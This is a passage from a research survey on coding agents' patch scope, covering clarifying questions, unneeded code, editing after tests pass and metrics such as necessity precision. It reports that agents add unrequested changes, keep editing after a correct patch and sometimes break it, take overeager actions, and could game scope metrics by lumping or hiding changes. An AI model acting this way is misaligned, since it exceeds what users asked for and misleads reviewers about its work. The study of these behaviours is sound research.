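How often agents asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 45% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference between harnesses comes from a built-in tool for questioning the user. Agents also asked more often when the target was vaguer,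 but not consistently when the intended action was vaguer. A plausible reason is that an agent can easily ask "which branch do you mean?", whereas a vague action gives it less to ask about.

### Ask first, or act on a reasonable reading?

The main argument for asking the user first is that they often have information the agent can't find. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared agents that could consult the user with agents that couldn't. Consulting the user improved results by up to 74%. But the models had trouble telling which requests lacked information, so letting an agent ask doesn't ensure that it asks at the right time.

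The argument for acting without asking is that questions also take the user's time, and many wrong guesses are quick to fix. If an agent renames `d` to `day` and the user dislikes it, undoing the change takes less time than answering a question about it. A finished patch can even be the clearest way to ask, because the user sees exactly what the agent proposes. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 underspecified programming tasks, found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The answers may add irrelevant information that cancels out any benefit.

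Agents do not yet strike this balance well. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks a question if they behave differently. This tests almost directly whether a request is underspecified, but it leads to many unnecessary questions, probably because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

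*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) argues that agents should look for problems before anyone asks, then notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent. The agent should choose the response whose expected benefit most outweighs the disruption to the developer. It should draft a change when the work has little ambiguity, ask when it doesn't know what the developer intends, and stay silent when the matter can wait. It should also be able to point to the evidence for each finding and learn from how the developer responds.

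Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. As a rough calculation, if a question takes up 12 minutes of the developer's time and undoing a wrong guess would take an hour, asking saves time on average when the guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A question is less disruptive if the agent asks it at the start, while the user is still thinking about the request.

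The proposal is a position paper without measured results, and its survey of public documents found no coding agent in use that clearly weighs the cost of interrupting. In a later post, Google describes a preliminary test based on 705 bugs from its own projects. The researchers grouped related bugs to infer a broader goal, such as making a component more reliable, and checked whether an agent could identify the underlying problem. After one round of exploring the code, the agent's findings had an average relevance of 4.5 out of 5. Its top five recommendations included a correct finding in 33% of cases after two rounds and 57% after three. The reported results don't cover whether developers wanted to hear about the findings at that moment.

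Proactive agents don't have to make more unrequested changes, because they can notify the user of a problem instead of changing the code. This lets them be useful beyond the request without enlarging the patch. An agent asked to clean up the date parser could delete the unused variable, rename `d`, and mention that `format_date` has similar problems and that the old date format may be obsolete. The user could then decide what to do about both without having to review or undo unrequested changes.

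The best default therefore depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Acting on a narrow, reasonable reading makes sense if the user will review the patch and can easily reverse it, but asking first makes more sense if the possible readings lead to materially different behaviour or the action is hard to undo.

Measuring how an agent clarifies scope requires a record of the conversation as well as the patch. SWE-bench provides no one to answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask one gets the same score as an agent that fails. A study of underspecified requests could instead include a simulated user that answers from a fixed set of responses. It could also report how many questions the agent asked alongside its required, permitted and forbidden changes, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect overreach score by asking about every line.

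## When do extra changes enter a patch, and what alters their number?

An agent can arrive at the same patch in different ways. In the `parse_date` example, it might have written the type guard as part of its first solution, added it while looking for the cause of the error and forgotten to remove it, or added it after fixing the error and seeing its tests pass. A harness could delete forgotten debugging code in the second case or end the run sooner in the third, but neither remedy would help if the first solution was already too large. Because the diff is the same in all three cases, telling them apart requires the record of the agent's steps.

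### Tracing each unit to a step

The record lists the agent's edits but not the state of the files after each one, so Goel and colleagues reconstruct those states.

1. A program takes the original files and repeats the agent's edits in order. It notes which step last wrote each line and which step removed each deleted line.
2. It compares the result with the submitted patch and drops the run if they differ. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of runs matched exactly.
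3. It assigns each unit to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines.
4. Two fixed rules and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, label the purpose of each of those steps. For example, an edit that adds only print or logging statements counts as a probe, meaning an attempt to test a guess about the bug.

In their version of the `parse_date` example, the agent adds the type guard and the debug log to investigate the bug, then writes the fix and renames the variable while refining it. Two of the three unneeded units therefore come from debugging. The SWE-bench Verified results show a different pattern in real patches.

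| Purpose of the step | Code units it wrote | Share of those that were unneeded | Share of all unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | 13,114 | 25% | 83% |
| Refine an existing fix | 1,512 | 29% | 11% |
| Probe | 302 | 40% | 3% |
| Reproduce the error | 109 | 30% | 1% |
| Clean up | 150 | 53% | 2% |

Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units (3.9%) during debugging steps. Debugging code that stays in the patch is more likely than other code to be unneeded, but agents leave very little of it there. They wrote 83% of the unneeded units during fix steps, but they also wrote 86% of all the code then, so the 83% doesn't mean that fix steps are especially wasteful.

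Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that debugging would account for at least 40% of the unneeded changes. With tests included, the figure is 25.7%, but nearly all of those units are tests that the agent wrote before the fix and kept. A test that still checks for the bug isn't a leftover, so the code-only figure seems better, even though the researchers adopted it after a pilot.

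The 3.9% could be somewhat too low. If an agent adds a guard as a probe and rewords it while writing the fix, the method assigns the guard to the fix. The labels are also uncertain. A second model agreed with the first on whether a step was debugging for 89% of 10,000 steps, but kappa was only 0.55, and no person checked the labels. The most common disagreement was over steps that the first model labelled as reproducing the error and the second as fixing it. Using the second model's labels for those steps would lower the debugging share. Even if all refinement counted as debugging, the share would be only 14.8%.

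On DeepSWE's longer tasks, agents wrote 72% of the unneeded code in fix steps and 22% in refinement steps, so refinement accounts for a larger share than on the shorter tasks. Both sets contain only successful runs, and agents that fail may leave more unneeded code.

### Editing after the tests pass

In 4,860 of the 6,728 runs on SWE-bench Verified, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point after it had started changing the source code. The agent kept editing in 3,035 of these (62%). Goel and colleagues recovered the patch from the point when the tests passed and compared it with the final one. The table covers the 2,939 cases in which the agent kept editing and the patch still solved the task.

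| Effect of the later edits on the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed source code | 208 (7%) |
| Changed only tests, documentation or configuration | 1,472 (50%) |
| None, because the edits cancelled out | 1,259 (43%) |

Edits cancel out when, for example, an agent writes a temporary script and then deletes it.

Agents thus often keep working after their tests pass, but they seldom change the program after that. Most of the surplus code is already in the patch when the tests pass. Submitting the patches as they stood then would have reduced the number of code units by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269, and raised necessity precision (the share of units that the tests need) by 0.01. Late work accounts for more of the added tests and documentation, some of which the project may require.

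Passing its own tests is also an imperfect sign that an agent has met the goal. The tests may check too little or expect the wrong result, and Chen and colleagues note that a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. In Goel and colleagues' data, 97.3% of the earlier patches already passed the task tests, but the sample included only runs that ended in success, which inflates the figure. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) included failed runs by eight open models. The hidden task tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the project's tests had passed when the agent ran them.

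The task tests give a firmer marker of when a patch is first correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step and later ran the task tests on each distinct version, without telling the agent the results. In their main experiments with two open models, 35% to 60% of the steps in the median successful run came after the first correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and then took another ten steps.

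Running tests and other verification took up 48% to 63% of those extra steps, and exploring the project took up another 15% to 29%. Source edits made up only 2% to 6%, except for the model Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, where they reached 19%. The generally small share of edits fits the finding that late edits rarely enlarge the program. Some checking after the first correct patch is sensible because the agent can't see the task tests, so the measured lag is an upper limit on what better timing could save.

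Continued editing can do more harm in runs that Goel and colleagues left out. Cim and colleagues found that between 1% and 8% of runs that reached a correct patch ended with an incorrect one. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) identified five runs in which an edit matched the developers' fix and passed all the tests, but a later edit damaged or overwrote it.

Late changes can help too. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent changed a patch that had already passed the agent's tests twice. For every 100 such changes, the number of correct patches rose by seven or eight with the model Qwen3.6-27B and fell by 18 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A rule that ends runs early would therefore help DeepSeek-V4-Flash but hurt Qwen3.6-27B.

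Instructions did little to make agents stop. When the researchers offered Qwen3.6-27B the chance to submit at its first passing test, it accepted in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the other cases, the patch already passed the task tests. The standard prompt's instruction to test edge cases before finishing might explain the extra work, but replacing it with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4%. Training the model on its own runs, truncated after the second pass, reduced the cost by 30%. The trained model solved 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

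### Do revision and broad context enlarge patches?

Luo and colleagues looked for causes in the systems' design. They classified the systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by whether they revise a candidate patch in rounds (iterative refinement) and by how they choose which code to give the model.

| Design | Average increase in changed lines over the developers |
|---|---|
| With iterative refinement | +406% |
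| Without iterative refinement | +96% |
| Model sees a fixed-size window of text | +300% |
| Model sees the full repository | +221% |
| Model's view changes as it works | +106% |
| Model sees code organized by structure, such as functions | +73% |

Refinement is clearly linked to larger patches on average, but the link is modest for individual patches. The reported effect size implies that a patch from a refining system is larger than one from a non-refining system in about 60% of random pairs. The link with broad context is weaker. Systems that show the model the full repository make larger patches than those that organize the code by structure, but those that use a fixed window make the largest patches on average, and a window is not obviously broader than a repository. How the code is organized may matter more than how much of it the model sees.

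The result on refinement seems to conflict with the step records, in which agents wrote only 11% of the unneeded code during refinement, because the two studies count different things. Luo and colleagues include tests and scripts, so an agent that spends ten steps writing tests after a fix makes its patch much larger by their count without adding unneeded code. Half of the late changes that Goel and colleagues found were of this kind.

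The two studies also make different comparisons. Luo and colleagues compare whole systems, which differ in their models, prompts and tools as well as in refinement, and they describe the results as associations. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks averaged +223%, against +118% for the 12 that solved the fewest, so the association with refinement could partly reflect other features of strong systems. (Both averages exclude the four systems with the most extreme patches.) Goel and colleagues examine steps within runs that could all involve revision, so they have no unrevised runs for comparison. A loop of testing and revising might also lead a model to write a more elaborate first fix, and the step record would list that code under the fix.

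The findings are therefore compatible, but neither shows what would happen if the same agent stopped revising. Researchers could test this by running one model on the same tasks with and without rounds of revision and grading the code separately from the tests.

### Asking for smaller changes

Zhu and colleagues added the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a request to fix and complete a function. Across their 50 model configurations, the average excess edit distance fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Added cognitive complexity fell by 27%, and the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess edit distance fell most for the configurations that had rewritten the most code. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning went from 0.299 to 0.159, though this was still about twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without the clause.

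This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the models and tasks stayed the same and only the wording changed. The effect also held when three models repaired 100 functions eight times each. In a test with Qwen3-14B, stronger wording had a larger effect.

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Excess edit distance | Functions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
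| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The three-line limit suits this benchmark unusually well because no reference repair changes more than two lines. On a real issue, the same limit could force an agent to leave work undone.

For whole projects, the evidence looks much less encouraging. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, systems with an explicit instruction to keep patches small averaged +209%, and those without one averaged +191%. Systems whose prompts only implied a preference for small changes averaged +50%. But these are different systems, and designers may be more likely to add an explicit instruction when their system writes long patches. The comparison can't show whether the instruction failed or the patches would have been even longer without it.

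Another of their experiments suggests that prompting can shrink repository patches. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make finished patches from four systems more concise. For OpenHands, the average excess over the developers' patches fell from +127% to +8%, but the number of solved tasks dropped from 359 to 330. Deleted tests can't explain much of the reduction in size, because only six of the solved OpenHands patches had contained test or script edits.

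Several explanations could account for the gap between functions and projects:

- **The instruction may not cover the additions.** A new test file leaves all the existing code intact, so an agent can obey a request to preserve code and still submit a much longer patch.
- **There may be less surplus code to remove.** An agent in a project doesn't have to return whole functions.
- **The agent may not know what is necessary yet.** In a short function, the bug is somewhere in plain view. In a project, an agent may add checks because it is unsure of the cause, and it can judge them better once it has a working patch.
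- **The instruction may correct a misunderstanding that is specific to short repairs.** Zhu and colleagues suggest that models act as though the user wants robust code, and that the clause tells them to recover the original instead.

None of these has been tested directly. Zhu and colleagues showed that the clause works on functions, but a model that obeyed it would give the same results as one that misunderstood the task. Goel and colleagues planned to test whether such instructions reduce the unneeded code agents write in fix steps, but didn't run the experiment.

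### Reasoning, model size and training

Extended reasoning has no consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without it on functions that both versions repaired. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs noticeably more complex. With the preservation clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller edits when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 made larger ones.

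Larger models don't reliably edit less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model, although larger models generally repaired more functions. The smallest models in the family fixed too few bugs for their figures to be informative.

The relation between overall ability and surplus code depends on the tasks. On short functions, the models that repaired the most also tended to rewrite the least. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision (−0.10). On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that stronger models tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 when each model was compared with the others on the same tasks, so harder tasks needing larger patches are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stronger models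 may build more complete features than the tests check.

Training has a clearer effect, at least on functions. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many repairs and learns from a score for each. When the score depended only on correctness, a small Qwen3 model had an excess of 0.189 on types of bug that were new to it. Also lowering the score for each unnecessary edit reduced the excess to 0.050 and raised the share of functions repaired from 73.5% to 78.2%. This supports the suspicion that pass-or-fail training gives models little reason to avoid extra changes. When the model was instead taught to imitate minimal repairs, it did very well on familiar types of bug but repaired only 46% of the functions with unfamiliar ones.

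### The harness

Goel and colleagues also compared final patches from other harnesses with patches by the same model in Copilot CLI, using only tasks solved in both setups.

| Benchmark | Other harness | Models | Necessity precision there | Necessity precision in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 3 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Copilot coding agent | 1 | 0.903 | 0.910 |
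| SWE-bench Verified | VS Code agent mode | 1 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| DeepSWE | Claude Code | 3 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| DeepSWE | Codex CLI | 6 | 0.787 | 0.794 |

No pair differs by more than 0.007, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash differ by 0.133 on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. The amount of unneeded code seems to depend far more on the model than on the harness, although the comparison covers few models and none of the Gemini Flash models that stood out.

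Harnesses do affect how agents work. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B took 93 steps per run in SWE-agent and 51 in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. After its tests had passed twice on the same patch, it changed the patch again in 40% of cases in SWE-agent and 10% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent includes a review step before submission, which may prompt some of these changes. Harnesses also differed widely in how often agents took overeager actions. A small difference in necessity precision therefore doesn't mean that two harnesses produce equally restrained agents, because necessity precision reflects only the code in the patch.

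## Do the measures agree, and what should a study report?

The measures count different things, so they can disagree about a patch even when each is calculated correctly. The table shows nine of them for the 30-line `parse_date` patch. Excess edit distance is calculated assuming that the original function body has 40 tokens and that the renamed variable occurs three times.

| Measure | Result | Extras that count against the patch |
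|---|---|---|
| Task tests | Solved | None |
| All changed lines | 15 times the developer's | All five |
| Changed lines of code | 4 times the developer's | Type guard, log, renamed variable |
| Files the developer didn't touch | 2 | Test file, changelog |
| Added branches | 2, against the developer's 1 | Type guard |
| Changed code lines that the tests never run | 1 of 8 | Second line of the type guard |
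| Excess edit distance | 0.27 | Type guard, log, renamed variable |
| Necessity precision under the task tests | 0.25 | Type guard, log, renamed variable |
| Necessity precision if any change in behaviour counts as needed | 0.50 | Log, renamed variable |

Each measure leaves out some kinds of change. Counting code lines excludes the test file and the changelog, and comparing files finds only those two. The branch and coverage measures find only the type guard, because the log and the renamed variable add no new path and run in every ordinary test.

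Excess edit distance and necessity precision penalize the same three extras but weight them differently. In excess edit distance, the guard accounts for 11 of the 20 surplus tokens and the renamed variable for three, while necessity precision counts each as one unit. If the four code edits formed a single block, necessity precision would rise to 1, but excess edit distance would still be 0.27. In the last row, the guard counts as needed simply because it does something.

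Even measures of size can rank the same two repairs differently. When Zhu and colleagues counted changed lines or syntax-tree parts instead of tokens, the ranking of their trained models stayed the same (the correlation with the token measure was about 0.91). But CodeBLEU, a similarity score that rewards long runs of shared tokens, gave different results. In two cases, o4-mini fixed the bug and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated the rewrites as smaller because the renaming had broken up the shared runs.

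### Necessity and size compared directly

Goel and colleagues tested how well two measures predict which of the agents' code units lie outside every function that the developers touched. They scored each measure by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random unit from outside those functions as more suspect than a random unit from inside them, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1.

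Under the removal method, a unit counts as unneeded if the task tests pass without it. This method scored 0.718, flagging 62% of the units outside the developers' functions and about 18% of those inside. Unit size scored 0.478, so larger units were no more likely than smaller ones to lie outside the developers' functions. For whole patches, the share of unneeded lines had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of code outside those functions, compared with 0.25 for size relative to the developer patch and 0.21 for edit distance.

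This is only modest support for the removal method, because location is a poor stand-in for scope. For example, all three surplus code edits in `parse_date` lie inside the function that the developer changed. The comparison may also favour the removal method, because the developers wrote the task tests for their own changes.

A simple count of code lines is a reasonable way to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, though a weak guide to any particular patch. Across all 18 models, the figures published by Goel and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.84 between writing less code and having higher necessity precision. Some of this comes from the three Gemini Flash models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which do worst on both measures, but the correlation is still about 0.68 without them. An atypical pair, which Goel and colleagues point out, is Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These models write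 0.86 and 0.84 times as much code as the developers, but differ in necessity precision (0.922 and 0.887).

### Do the rankings hold across benchmarks?

The models' rankings by necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE have a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash do badly on both. But GPT-5.6 Luna ranks first on SWE-bench Verified and tenth of 17 on DeepSWE, where its score is based on only 23 solved tasks. So a ranking on one benchmark is useful evidence about the ranking on another, but can't replace a new measurement.

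The relation to resolve rate is less stable, with a correlation of −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.59 on DeepSWE. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The two sets of models are not identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved too few DeepSWE tasks to be included there. On SWE-bench Verified, it has the lowest resolve rate and below-average necessity precision. Without it, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified is about −0.25, and chance could easily produce the remaining gap with only 17 models.
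- Those 17 models are closer together on SWE-bench Verified, where they solved 72% to 89% of the tasks, than on DeepSWE, where they solved 21% to 68%. A narrow range makes any relation harder to detect.
- More than half of the SWE-bench Verified patches have a single code unit and score 1 automatically, which could hide a relation. This explanation seems unlikely, because the correlation is still about zero (−0.01) when Goel and colleagues leave those patches out.
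- New features give a capable model more room to build things that the tests don't check. In line with this, the DeepSWE correlation is also negative among OpenAI's models, Anthropic's and Google's taken separately, so it doesn't arise just because one company's models are both capable and wordy.

The last explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the extra code is a fault. Goel and colleagues report behavioural probes only for SWE-bench Verified, so nobody knows how much of the untested code for DeepSWE does something the developers' version also does.

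### Smaller patches that no longer work

A measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to improve the score. An agent could raise its necessity precision by writing everything in one block, or lower its file count by putting unrelated changes in a file it already has to edit. It could also make its patch smaller by leaving out part of the fix.

Luo and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining smaller patches for four agent systems, which had originally solved between 254 and 359 tasks each.

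| Method | Change in solved tasks per system |
|---|---|
| Ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patch | −29 to −44 |
| Write a new patch with AdaPatcher or PRepair, two methods that train models to make small repairs | −49 to −102 |
| Extract the fix with the untangling method Atomizer | −160 to −217 |
| Shorten the patch with RECAP, a refiner trained for the purpose | −4 to +24 |

The paper's summary gives a loss of 49 to 217 tasks for all the alternatives to RECAP, which overlooks the smaller losses from prompting.

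RECAP uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was first trained on pairs of long and short patches, including some patches that needed no shortening, and then trained to favor developers' patches over longer ones it had produced itself. On average, RECAP reduced the agents' total changes from 242% above the developers' to 4% above. Net changes, meaning lines added minus lines deleted, fell from 348% above the developers' to 40% below.

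The number of solved tasks can rise even when some working patches break. Across the four systems, RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked and repaired 121 that had not. In another mode, it keeps a shortened patch only if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. This prevents such losses and produces the paper's largest gain, 42 tasks, but an agent on a real project would not have those tests.

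It is also unclear whether the refined patches are closer to what was requested. They change about as many lines as the developers' patches but add less to the program, which suggests they delete more existing code. No human reviewer checked whether those deletions were in scope.

Two training experiments show that a single measure can mislead. After only the first stage of its training, RECAP had the best results on Halstead time, an estimate of programming effort based on the operators and operands in the code. But it also solved the fewest tasks, an average of 276 per system, compared with 293 for the untrained model and 332 for the fully trained one. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained to imitate minimal repairs had an average excess edit distance of −0.008 on unfamiliar types of bug, slightly better than the reference repairs, but that average covers only the 46% of functions it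 repaired.

Goel and colleagues tried to remove unneeded code automatically, using only the tests an agent could see, which were those it had written and those already in the project. Their program reverts one code unit at a time and leaves it out if those tests still pass, but it never removes the last unit. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded units, as determined by the task tests and behavioural probes together. But more than half of the units it removed were needed, mostly to handle cases that the visible tests didn't check.

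This pruning broke 10.9% of the 2,495 patches in the experiment, but that figure understates the risk because 1,468 of the patches had only one code unit, so the program could not change them. All the failures were therefore among the other 1,027 patches, and pruning broke about 26% of those. Average necessity precision rose from 0.936 to 0.975. When the program removed only the units that the model had also failed to justify in a review of its own patch, it broke 1.7% of patches but found only 27% of the unneeded code.

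A smaller patch is therefore not necessarily closer to the request.

### A reporting protocol

The following steps would avoid most of these problems.

1. **Fix the scope standard before running any agent.** For each task, list the changes that are required, permitted and forbidden. Publish the exact prompt too, because Qu and colleagues found in their pilot that stating the scope changes how agents behave. Researchers should also register their main analysis and disclose any later changes to it.
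2. **Include tasks that need no change and tasks that need a broad one.** Tasks that need no change are realistic, since Gloaguen and colleagues cite a finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. The set should also contain half-finished fixes, to catch agents that stop too readily, and jobs such as renaming a function throughout a project, to catch agents that always edit as little as possible.
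3. **Separate code from tests and documentation.** Report the size and necessity of the code on its own, and judge added tests and documentation by the project's rules.
4. **Grade the developers' patches in the same way.** Use the same rules for dividing patches into units and the same oracle. It is worth reporting results under a second oracle too, because the comparison between agents and developers can change sign. Researchers should also check how much of the code the tests run. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* offers an optional check that excludes any line that no test runs.
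5. **Report underreach alongside overreach.** *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does this by pairing precision with the share of bugs fixed. The resolve rate should cover every attempted task, and the study should state how many failed runs its measures of excess leave out.
6. **Give both per-patch and pooled figures.** Label each one clearly, so that readers don't compare an average from one study with a pooled share from another.
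7. **Give intervals.** Researchers should calculate them by resampling whole tasks, because units from the same task are not independent. Even 200 tasks leave considerable uncertainty. In the test by Gloaguen and colleagues, the rates at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone differed by 4.5 percentage points. Each rate had a margin of almost seven points, so the difference could be due to chance.
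8. **Have people label a sample of units.** They should do so before seeing any automatic verdict. Goel and colleagues plan to start with 80 units and expand to 200, with a third person to settle disagreements, if kappa is below 0.6. For a share near 50%, the margin of error would be about 11 points with 80 units and 7 with 200. Half of their 80 units are unneeded by design, so an estimate for all patches would have to weight the labels accordingly.

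Removing units one by one takes the most compute, roughly one test run for each of the 15,191 code units in the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches. A team without enough compute for this could report the number of code lines relative to the developers' patches, the resolve rate and the human labels. Those would probably be enough to compare models on similar tasks, but they wouldn't show which parts of a patch to remove.
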